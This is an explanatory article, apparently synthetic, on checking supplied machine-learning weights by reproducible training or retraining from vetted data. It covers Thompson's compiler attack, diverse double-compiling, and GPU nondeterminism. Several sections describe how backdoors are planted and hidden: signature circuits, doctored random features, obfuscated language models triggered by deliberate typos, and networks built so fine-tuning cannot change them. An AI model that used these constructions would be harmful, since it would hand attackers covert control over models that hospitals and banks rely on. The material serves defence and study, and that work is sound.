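# Reproducible training and retraining from trusted data as alternatives to inspecting models

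## Why retrain a model instead of inspecting it

A machine-learning model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts those numbers, step by step, until the model produces useful outputs. Few of the organisations that use large models train them. Most obtain the weights from a supplier, and must decide how far to trust a file whose making they did not see. They can inspect it, which means searching the weights or the model's behaviour for signs of tampering. Reproducible training and retraining from trusted data are the alternatives to inspection. A training run is reproducible if somebody else can repeat it from the same inputs and arrive at the same model. Retraining means producing new weights from vetted data, that is, data whose origin and content the buyer has checked to a stated standard. ("Buyer" here covers anyone who takes a model from someone else,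 whether or not money changes hands.)

Suppose a hospital has downloaded a language model to summarise patient records, and its staff have run several thousand test prompts without finding anything wrong. The supplier first pretrained the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, then fine-tuned it by adjusting the weights further on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular use. A number called the seed fixes the pseudo-random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppliers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. The hospital has seen none of this and has only the final weights and its own test results.

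The staff were looking for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, an odd turn of phrase in a referral letter might cause the model to leave the patient's allergies out of its summary. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour.

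### Why a clean test is weak evidence

The hospital's testers draw prompts from the kind of text they expect to see, so the attacker had good reason to choose a trigger that does not appear in such text.

Average accuracy reveals almost nothing about whether a model has a backdoor. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, trained small image classifiers on a standard set of photographs in ten classes. A clean classifier labelled 81.4% of ordinary test images correctly, and one with a backdoor planted through its training data labelled 81.2% correctly. When a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard was added to the bottom left corner of each image, the clean classifier still scored 77.8%, but the backdoored one fell to 10.1%, about the same as guessing. These figures slightly overstate how well a typical attack works, because the researchers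 trained 50 models for each attack and kept the most effective, but a real attacker could do the same.

Triggers can be much harder to find by chance than a checkerboard. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a trigger that requires the same token (a word or part of a word) to appear at certain positions in a text and not at certain others. For example, a violent passage gets past a filter for harmful text if the word "and" appears in the right pattern. The pattern has 22 bits of entropy, so someone who knew the style of the trigger and guessed patterns at random would find the right one about once in 2²² tries, or roughly four million. The pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. A tester with a fast computer could try four million candidates, but would first have to guess the style of the trigger and know what change in the output to look for. The version for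 images has 300 bits of entropy, which makes for too many possible patterns to try.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy check on held-out applications, but the firm sells applicants a service that guarantees approval by changing the last few digits of the amount requested. Random spot-checks miss this because the altered applications are so rare. The researchers also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors, and they call for remedies that do not depend on detection.

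### Three routes around the supplied weights

The most thorough remedy is a rebuild, in which the buyer trains a model from random weights with data and code that the buyer controls or has checked. A partial reset takes less computation. The buyer replaces some of the supplied weights with random values, or adds noise to them, and then retrains on vetted data, hoping to break the backdoor while keeping most of the model's abilities. In distillation, the buyer trains a fresh model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the supplied model, the teacher. The student may train only on text the teacher produced (sequence distillation), or it may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token (logit distillation).

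The top row of the table below shows what each route retains from the supplier. The other rows show what the buyer must still trust.

| | Rebuild | Partial reset | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from the supplier | No weights; perhaps the architecture, the code or the choice of data | The architecture, and all weights left in place or merely blurred by noise | The teacher's outputs |
| Data | The whole training corpus | The smaller retraining set | The prompts given to the teacher |
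| Teacher outputs | None | None | All of them, since they are the training data |
| Code and hardware | Architecture code, training code, compilers, processors | The same | The same, for the student |
| Random numbers | Starting weights and data order | Replacement values or noise, and data order | The student's starting weights and data order |

Retraining a model from scratch can leave a backdoor in place, because discarding the weights removes only what the attacker stored in them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this with three backdoored image classifiers. The defender reset every weight and trained on a different set of images, which completely removed the two backdoors stored in the weights. The third was in the architecture, the code that specifies how the network's layers connect. The attacker had added a connection that carried the raw image to a late layer, where a fixed calculation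 added roughly nothing for ordinary images and a large number for images containing a checkerboard trigger. Retraining did not change that calculation, and the trigger still reduced accuracy to chance. A buyer who reads the architecture code has a fair chance of spotting such a connection, because the attack needs a path from the input to the output that an honest design would lack.

An attacker can also add a backdoor through a machine-learning compiler, which translates a finished model into instructions for particular hardware. Clifford and colleagues altered a compiler so that it inserted a backdoor during translation. Clean data and honest training do not prevent this, because the backdoor is added after training. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that works with an official, unmodified compiler. The attacker prepares a model that does not respond to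 the trigger and passes four backdoor detectors. After compilation, the model responds to the trigger every time. Retraining the model from scratch would defeat this attack, which depends on weights the attacker prepared, but testing the model before compiling it would not.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for one simple family of models, a trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers alone. A buyer who hires someone else's computers for retraining should therefore supply the random numbers. An attacker can also plant examples in the training data, so the safety of the retrained model depends on how well the data was vetted.

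### The precedent in ordinary software

Programmers met this problem decades earlier. A compiler turns the readable source code they write into an executable that people mostly cannot read. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) showed that reading the source code guarantees little about the executable. He first changed a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this change, so he added another, which took effect when the compiler compiled itself and inserted both changes into the new copy. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the changes from the source. From then on, every new compiler built from the clean source would carry the attack, with "no trace in source anywhere".

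The standard answer came from an idea of Henry Spencer's, which Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out and proved formally. Write c(s, X) for the executable that results from compiling source s with compiler X. The suspect compiler is A, its claimed source is s_A, and s_P is the source of the "parent" compiler that supposedly produced it. The checker picks an unrelated compiler T and proceeds in two steps:

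1. Compile the parent's source with T, which gives c(s_P, T). Its bits will differ from those of the original parent, because T is a different compiler, but it should do the same job.
2. Use that result to compile s_A, which gives c(s_A, c(s_P, T)).

If the parent is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, the final result should equal A bit for bit. If it does, A corresponds to its source. An attacker could avoid detection only by also corrupting T in a way that affects this computation. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC. The method does not show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read the source.

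The independence of the trusted compiler T matters a lot. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler, rebuilt it on three operating systems with three versions of GCC and got identical bits each time. Wheeler gives this only limited credit because all three checks used the same family of compiler. He also recounts what happened when Thompson tried his own attack on real users. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte with each recompilation, and the users tinkered with it until they broke the self-copying part. Wheeler knows of no evidence that they recognised it as an attack.

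The reproducible-builds movement applies bit-for-bit comparison to software in general. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate identical copies of the result. Independent builders can then publish checksums (short fingerprints of a file), and a user can refuse a download that does not match. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, point to the SolarWinds attack, disclosed in December 2020, in which intruders inserted malicious code into a company's software at build time and used it to breach several branches of the US government. Most obstacles to reproducible builds turned out to be mundane. Programs embed the build date or the folder they were built in, or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. To find such faults, the volunteers behind Debian, a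 version of the Linux operating system, build every package twice in deliberately different conditions, with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead.

By 2021, more than 95% of Debian's roughly 30,000 packages in development built reproducibly. In May 2026 the project made reproducibility a requirement. Gevers (2026) wrote in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages" and that the project's software would now block new packages that fail the test, but soon added that there would be exceptions. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, over 98% of packages for the next release had already been reproduced. Reproducibility protects users only if someone rebuilds the packages and compares the results, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist.

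### From compilers to training runs

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (June 2026), Masayuki Hatta of Surugadai University in Japan proposed applying the practice to AI. Copyleft licences oblige anyone who distributes a program to supply its source. Hatta argues that they worked because a repeatable process led from source to program. Model weights have no single equivalent source, because they depend jointly on the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn, the software tools and the hardware. If a supplier releases only some of these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or even check that the weights came from the stated procedure. Since nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them, Hatta concludes that "the only available form of audit is procedural", which means confirming that the claimed inputs give the claimed output. "Only" is too strong, because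 existing detectors catch some backdoors, but the cases above show why a buyer might not want to depend on them.

Hatta's requirements begin with a complete, machine-readable list of inputs, including the exact corpus, and a training process that produces identical bits each time it is run. If that isn't possible, the supplier should state a numerical tolerance and the statistical test that certifies it, because two runs of the same code on graphics processors can produce different weights. Hatta regards this as a tractable engineering problem.

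The training data is a harder problem, because a corpus can run to billions of documents and privacy or copyright law often forbids the supplier to share it. Wheeler's method was worthwhile because, once source and executable agreed, programmers could read the source code, which they do every day. Even if the supplier could share the corpus, no one would read billions of documents. If the corpus is poisoned, a perfectly reproducible run reproduces the backdoor too, and the backdoored model passes the checksum comparison.

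Cost also undercuts the comparison. Debian can afford to build everything twice routinely, but Hatta concedes that fully reproducing a trillion-parameter model is "not a meaningful obligation to impose on most actors" at 2026 prices. Few users will ever retrain such a model, so Hatta would start with small models, let third parties rebuild only samples of a run, and have independent bodies publish the results. The hospital would then have to trust a verifier instead of the supplier, and there are few verifiers even for ordinary software, which is cheap to rebuild.

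### Checking the weights or replacing them

The purpose of a rebuild can be either to check that the supplied weights came from the inputs the supplier declared or to replace those weights with the buyer's own.

To check the supplied model, the hospital needs the supplier's actual data, code, settings and seed. If the rebuilt weights match, it can keep using the supplied model. It then knows how the supplier made the model, but not yet whether the inputs were sound. If the weights do not match, it has to work out whether the cause was tampering or an unrecorded detail of the run. The hospital needs nothing from the supplier if it only wants to replace the model, and it can choose different data and a different architecture. It does not compare the new model with the original, so it still does not know whether the original had a backdoor, but that no longer matters for its purposes. Partial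 resets and distillation can only be used to replace a model, because they produce weights that should differ from the supplier's even if the supplier was honest.

Wheeler considered the same choice when he asked why one would not always use the trusted compiler. One reason he gave is that a compiler simple enough to trust may be slow or lack features, much as a model trained on a small vetted corpus may be weaker than the one it replaces. Another is that an attacker would need to corrupt only the trusted compiler if everyone switched to it, but would need to corrupt two compilers if it were used to check another. Similarly, a hospital that rebuilds a model and discards the original relies entirely on its own data, tools and staff. Comparing the rebuilt model with the original would give the hospital a second safeguard, provided the supplier discloses enough about the original training run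 to make the comparison meaningful.

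## What has been proved about detecting and removing backdoors

A buyer can vet the code and all the training data, repeat the supplier's training run exactly, get matching weights, and still end up with a backdoored model. This follows from a theorem in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, which is also the source of the example of the bank and its backdoored loan classifier. The paper gives two main ways to hide a backdoor. The first hides it from anyone who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The second hides it even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data.

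### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of making a classifier. An honest procedure, Train, takes labelled data and returns a classifier h. A dishonest procedure, Backdoor, takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input x and compute a slightly different input x′ to which h̃ assigns the opposite label. This is more powerful than a fixed trigger, such as a checkerboard in the corner of a photograph, because the change can be tiny and depend on the input.

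The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test A can tell the two kinds of classifier apart:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The security parameter n works like the length of an encryption key. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, and negl(n) is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse polynomial. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the classifier, while white-box undetectability, which is much harder to achieve, also covers tests that receive the full architecture and weights.

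Undetectability is always relative to a stated training procedure, because the test has to distinguish h̃ from what that procedure would have produced. If honestly trained models pass accuracy checks, an undetectably backdoored h̃ must pass them too, because otherwise measuring accuracy would be an efficient test.

### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Nobody without the private key can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes that there are.

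The attacker starts with any finished model h and proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a private key and a public key.
2. Treat each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a string σ of n bits. In a loan application, σ could sit in the last digits of the numbers.
3. Add a circuit to the model that uses the public key to check whether σ is a valid signature on w and y. If it is, the model gives the answer that y specifies. Otherwise it gives the answer h would have given.

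To get a loan approved, the attacker sets y to "approve", signs the application and writes the signature into σ. These edits change at most n + 1 bits. A tester who cannot forge signatures will see only h's answers, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. Customers who have bought several doctored applications cannot use them to make another, a property the paper calls non-replicability.

Even an inspector with the weights cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored models disagree, but may well notice a signature checker inside a loan classifier. An exact rerun of the declared training procedure would also expose this attack, because the supplier added the checker after training and the rerun would produce a different model.

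### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction survives an exact rerun. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 for training a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed, and fits only the output weights to the data. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

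where each gᵢ is a vector of independent numbers from a normal distribution, each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the wᵢ are the output weights.

The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ from a doctored distribution, under which gᵢ·k almost always lands very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by nearly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign:

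cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier's answer flips unless x was extremely close to the boundary between the two answers. This works for any output weights that training produces, so the attacker needs to tamper only with the draw of the gᵢ.

An inspector would have to distinguish the doctored gᵢ from ordinary normal draws. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is infeasible if at least one of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. The problems are estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector and finding a full set of short independent vectors. Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for a one-hidden-layer network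 of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs), under a different hardness assumption.

This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. Anyone who obtains an altered application and its original can subtract one from the other to recover k, then add k to any other application.

The proof still holds if the supplier reveals all the random numbers. A buyer who repeats the run with those numbers gets the same gᵢ, output weights and backdoor, and the numbers pass every efficient test of randomness. If the buyer draws fresh numbers instead, gᵢ·k no longer lands near a half, and adding k has no special effect. The buyer must therefore control the randomness as well as the data. It would be safer to draw the numbers only after the supplier has committed to the data and code, since a supplier who knew the numbers in advance might tailor the data and code to them.

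Real training programs usually expand one short seed into all the random numbers they need. This gives a dishonest supplier much less freedom, since it can choose only the seed. The protection depends on the buyer checking that all the random numbers come from a standard generator. A supplier could also try many seeds and keep the one it liked best, so a seed it chose is weaker evidence than one the buyer chose.

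### Verified delegation

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider verified delegation, in which the supplier returns a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The buyer can check this proof with much less work than training would take. (Replay protocols, in which the buyer reruns parts of a recorded run, are a different approach.) A proof of correct execution does not by itself stop the random-feature attack, because the attacker does execute the algorithm correctly. The paper lists three remedies:

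- The buyer supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- The supplier proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

Producing such a proof takes the supplier considerably more work than training the model. The researchers hope that better techniques will reduce this work. They are more concerned that verified delegation suits buyers who know exactly what to run and lack only the computers. Many buyers also want the supplier to choose the architecture, data and training method, and a proof that the supplier trained the model as it said it would does not show that those choices are safe. The paper leaves that case open.

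### Backdoors that survive further training

A buyer who cannot verify the original training run might train the supplied model a little more to try to disrupt any backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (a measure of error) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If small changes in the weights do not affect the loss, gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

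Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can put any network into this state. The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to the voting unit's own weights don't alter the result either. The gradient is therefore zero, and further training steps never change the network. The new network computes the same function as the original, has one extra layer and is larger by only a constant factor.

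The theorem is less worrying in practice for three reasons. The proof uses threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, whereas modern networks use units whose outputs vary gradually so that gradient descent can train them. A buyer would also notice that fine-tuning had not changed any weights. Finally, the proof covers only losses computed from the network's outputs, so weight decay, a common addition that shrinks the weights directly, would still change them.

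The paper's informal argument about the signature backdoor seems more relevant in practice. The buyer's training data will contain no validly signed inputs, because nobody can forge them. The signature checker therefore rejects every example, and if it ends in a threshold unit or a ReLU, its weights receive no gradient. The rest of the model can learn normally while the checker stays intact. The paper leaves open whether an attacker can make the random-feature backdoor persist in this way. Neither argument covers a partial reset, which overwrites many weights at once without following a gradient. The evidence on resets comes from experiments.

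### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, provided that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The result requires a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. With this form, no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and give the same output on every input.

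An honest supplier in this scheme trains a network, converts it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier adds a hidden branch to the circuit just before obfuscating it. The branch stores a number, and it determines the network's output when one part of the input produces that number through a pseudo-random generator and another part contains a valid signature.

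The generator keeps the branch hidden. It stretches a seed of λ bits into a number of 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one, so the attacker could replace the stored number with a truly random one without detection. The generator can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible numbers, so a random number would almost certainly not be one of these, and the branch could never change the output. The circuit would then behave exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes circuits that behave identically indistinguishable to any efficient test. Therefore, no efficient test can distinguish the working backdoor from the clean model.

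For deep networks, the attacker writes the secret into the least significant bits of the input. Text has no such bits, so the language-model version also assumes a steganographic function that can hide a string of bits in a prompt and read it back. The researchers suggest deliberate typos, for example, with a misspelt word standing for 1 and a correctly spelt one for 0. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden string switches between them. This version omits the signature, and the researchers leave a non-replicable version to future work.

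Both versions require that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for indistinguishability obfuscation, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes it as still impractical. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models. An exact rerun would expose the attack, because the clean and backdoored circuits give different answers on triggered inputs. However, a supplier that obfuscates its models to protect its data and methods could use the same excuse to withhold what a rerun needs.

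All of these guarantees would fail if someone broke the cryptography behind them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a construction without this weakness. No test can distinguish its backdoored models from honestly trained ones, however much computation the test uses.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it. The simplest method, which Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, is to add random noise to many copies of an input and average the model's answers. This prevents very similar inputs from getting very different answers. More noise protects against larger alterations to the input but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere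 around a chosen input, so that the average is wrong too.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a way around this for certain tasks. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, they query the model at points that are each, taken alone, random across the whole range of inputs. An attacker who wants the model to pass an accuracy check can corrupt only a small share of that range, so most queries get good answers.

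Their guarantee applies to any supplied model with a low enough average error. The cleaned answers must also have a low average error, and they must be essentially the same as those of an ideal clean model, which depends on the task and not on the supplied model. This stops the attacker from steering any particular answer, though some answers may still be wrong. The buyer can check the supplied model's average error with a modest number of trusted labelled examples, but must assume that the correct answers follow a suitable kind of rule.

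The method is easiest to follow for a linear rule. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 10 + 4a + 2b milligrams, where a and b are two measurements from a patient, scaled so that (a, b) lies in a circle of radius 1. The hospital does not know the formula, but has a supplied model that gets most patients right. For a patient with measurements (0.2, 0.1), the correct dose is 11 mg, but a backdoor makes the model answer 50 mg. The hospital never asks the model about this patient directly:

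1. It picks a random point in the circle, say (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.5 away from the patient. The model answers 13 mg.
2. It picks another point on the straight line from the patient through the first point, say (0.65, 0.7), which is 0.75 away. The model answers 14 mg.
3. The dose rose by 1 mg over a distance of 0.25, or 4 mg per unit. Going back 0.5 units from the first point gives 13 − 2 = 11 mg, the correct dose.
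4. It repeats this along many random lines and takes the median, so that a few corrupted answers do not matter.

The method chooses the second point along the line, giving points farther from the patient a higher probability, by just enough that the second point, taken on its own, is also uniformly distributed over the circle. A uniform choice along the line would put too many points near the patient, where the attacker may have corrupted the answers.

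Extrapolation magnifies errors. If the first answer were 0.1 mg too high and the second 0.1 mg too low, the estimate would be 0.5 mg too high. The problem gets worse with more measurements, because random points in a high-dimensional ball tend to lie at nearly the same distance from the patient, which makes a slope hard to measure. The table shows this effect for each kind of rule, along with the trusted data that the cleaning uses. The buyer needs additional examples for the initial accuracy check.

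| The correct answers nearly follow | Result | Trusted labelled examples | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n inputs | One clean answer at a time | None | Grows by a factor of up to 20n |
| A linear function, with harmless random noise in the labels | One clean answer at a time, with no systematic bias | Some, to estimate the bias the attacker added | Grows by a factor of roughly n^0.9 |
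| A polynomial of degree d | One clean answer at a time | None | Grows by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes/no inputs | A complete clean model | Some, to refit the model | Hardly grows |

A function of yes/no inputs, coded as +1 and −1, can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs. It is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or reasonably large, as in shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The method queries the supplied model to find which products have large weights. An attacker cannot change which products these are without making the model noticeably inaccurate. The method then discards the supplied model and estimates the weights of those products from trusted data. For some of these functions, this takes polynomial time, whereas no polynomial-time method is known that works without the supplied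 model.

The methods also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known region, which is not true of patient records or prompts. No such method can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, knowing the answers at some inputs does not help predict the rest, and cleaning the model takes about as many examples as learning the task from scratch. Seeing the weights may not help either. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a similar negative result by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, which uses obfuscation and applies even to a defender with full access to the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their own results preliminary and leave open whether broader families of real-world tasks have the structure the methods need.

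### From theorems to real models

The white-box proof from 2022 covers networks whose hidden weights are drawn directly from a known random distribution. An inspector can use that distribution to work out what an honest model looks like, but the proof shows that the backdoored model looks the same. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the weights of a pretrained model follow no distribution that anyone can write down, so the proof does not apply to them. It also notes that the 2022 work included no test on a real architecture. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether an attacker could build the backdoor with ordinary numerical libraries and which parts are harder than the theory suggests.

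The cryptographic guarantees are also asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as the security parameter grows. A buyer cannot use them to work out how many hours of computation it would take to find a backdoor in a particular model. The guarantees do not apply to backdoors in general. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning would usually not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can pick up traces of the poisoned examples.

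The proofs are not evidence of how often suppliers tamper with models. Counting known cases would not establish this either, because the count would miss any undetectable backdoor. Most attackers probably don't need lattice cryptography, since much cruder backdoors already pass an accuracy check.

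## Why the same training run ends in different weights

Rerunning the declared training can expose a backdoor that the supplier added afterwards, but only if an honest supplier's weights would match the rerun exactly. Two runs with the same data, code and seed usually end in different weights, even on the same machine, because graphics processors (GPUs) do not always add numbers in the same order. The buyer therefore cannot tell from mismatched checksums whether the supplier tampered with the weights.

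### Why the order of addition matters

Training programs store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on its order:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

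(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first sum, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. Swapping the two numbers in an addition never changes the result, but regrouping three or more numbers can.

Most rounding errors in training are much smaller than this, but there are a great many. Large runs also tend to use 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely. In BF16, a common one that keeps eight binary digits, 256 + 1 gives 256. Fixing the seed does not help, because the seed does not affect the order of the sums.

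### Where the order changes during training

A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. A kernel that adds a long list of numbers splits the list among the GPU's many processors, which work at the same time, and then combines their partial sums. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws such a sum as a tree in which every fork is one addition. The shape of the tree depends on settings that programmers choose for speed, such as how many threads share the work. Some kernels build a different tree each time they run, while others always build the same tree on a given machine but a different one on other machines.

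Atomic additions cause differences between runs on the same machine. They let many processors add to one shared total without overwriting each other's work. Whichever processor finishes first adds first, so small variations in timing change the order of the additions.

This happens mainly in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients used to adjust the weights. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that fast attention kernels split the backward pass across many processors, which each compute a small contribution to the same gradient and add it atomically. When they ran an identical backward pass ten times, the largest deviation in any gradient averaged 0.00024, or 0.00049 for causal attention, in which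 each token can draw only on earlier ones. In *FoldAttention*, Achanta (2026) ran three widely used kernels three times each on a range of input sizes. Each kernel's three runs gave identical bits on at most 8% of the sizes.

Matrix multiplication is less of a problem. Each number in the output is a sum of products, and one processor normally computes the whole sum in a fixed order. When the output is small, this would leave many processors idle, so programmers may use a "split-K" kernel, which splits each sum into pieces and then combines them, often with atomic additions. Qiang and colleagues note that training on large batches already keeps every processor busy, so turning split-K off slows training only slightly. The forward pass of attention usually computes each sum within a single block of threads, which keeps the order of addition fixed.

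When training uses several GPUs, each one typically works on part of a batch, and the GPUs then add their gradients together. Four GPUs might pass a running total around a ring, which gives ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄, or add in pairs, which gives (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄). Rounding can make the two results differ.

Finally, software often chooses the kernels automatically. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search on three types of NVIDIA GPU for nine sizes of matrix multiplication. The settings matched across all three GPUs for only three of the sizes. When the researchers repeated the search on a single GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine sizes, because several candidates were almost equally fast. NVIDIA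 does not publish how its matrix library, cuBLAS, selects kernels. Yang and colleagues point out that even a driver update can change the bits, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads.

### How far a small difference spreads

A rounding difference in the first step changes the weights slightly, which changes the next gradient and so every later step. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how sensitive training is to such changes. They removed all other sources of variation, trained a network up to a chosen point, and made two copies. They altered one copy slightly, then trained both on the same data in the same order.

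To compare the finished networks, they averaged the two sets of weights in various proportions and measured the loss of the blends. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and ℓ is the loss, the barrier between them is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

A barrier near zero means the blends work about as well as the originals, so the two runs have reached essentially the same solution, whereas a high barrier means they have reached different ones.

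In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a high barrier. The same change had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate reduced this early sensitivity but did not eliminate it. Two networks can look different just because their neurons are in a different order, but reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barriers. The researchers therefore think the networks had learned different functions, though a better matching method might still show that they are equivalent.

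The gap between the study's runs did not grow exponentially, as it would have in a simple chaotic system. Fine-tuning a pretrained network was generally much more stable than training from random weights, but more pretraining did not always help. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT on two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the highest barriers, and they found a similar pattern with the larger model OLMo on maths problems. A rebuild starts from random weights, so it goes through the most sensitive period, but a rerun from a late checkpoint skips it.

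Kwok and colleagues deliberately made changes larger than a typical rounding error, so Achanta's experiment provides more direct evidence. He trained a one-billion-parameter language model for 2,000 steps with several attention kernels, using the same starting weights and data order each time. Two runs with the same nondeterministic kernel had different losses during training. The final validation losses for all the kernels were between 3.939 and 3.951, so the differences barely affected quality. Two models with similar losses may still behave differently on some inputs, and same-seed reruns of another one-billion-parameter model, published in 2026, provide better evidence about that.

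### Four levels of sameness

Whether a rerun should produce the same weights depends on how closely the buyer's hardware and software match the supplier's. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode that replaces operations whose results vary with repeatable ones. According to Yang and colleagues, it raises an error if no repeatable version exists. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) limits this repeatability to "a specific platform, device, and PyTorch release".

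| What the two runs share | What can still change the bits | What PyTorch's deterministic mode offers |
|---|---|---|
| The same machine | Atomic additions, a new autotuning result | Repeatable operations, as long as the software stays the same |
| The same GPU type, on another machine | Also drivers and library versions | The same, if the platform and release match too |
| The same program, on different GPU types | Also kernel choice and the arithmetic of the chips | No guarantee |
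| The same program, on a different number of GPUs | Also how the run divides its batches and model, and the order in which GPUs add gradients | No guarantee, because the mode does not fix how the run divides its work |

Different GPU types can produce different results even if they add numbers in the same order. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication. Cooper and colleagues note that NVIDIA does not document how these circuits round intermediate results, and that the rounding differs between generations. Programs that appear to use 32-bit arithmetic may also run on tensor cores in a format called TF32, which reduces the precision of the inputs before they are multiplied.

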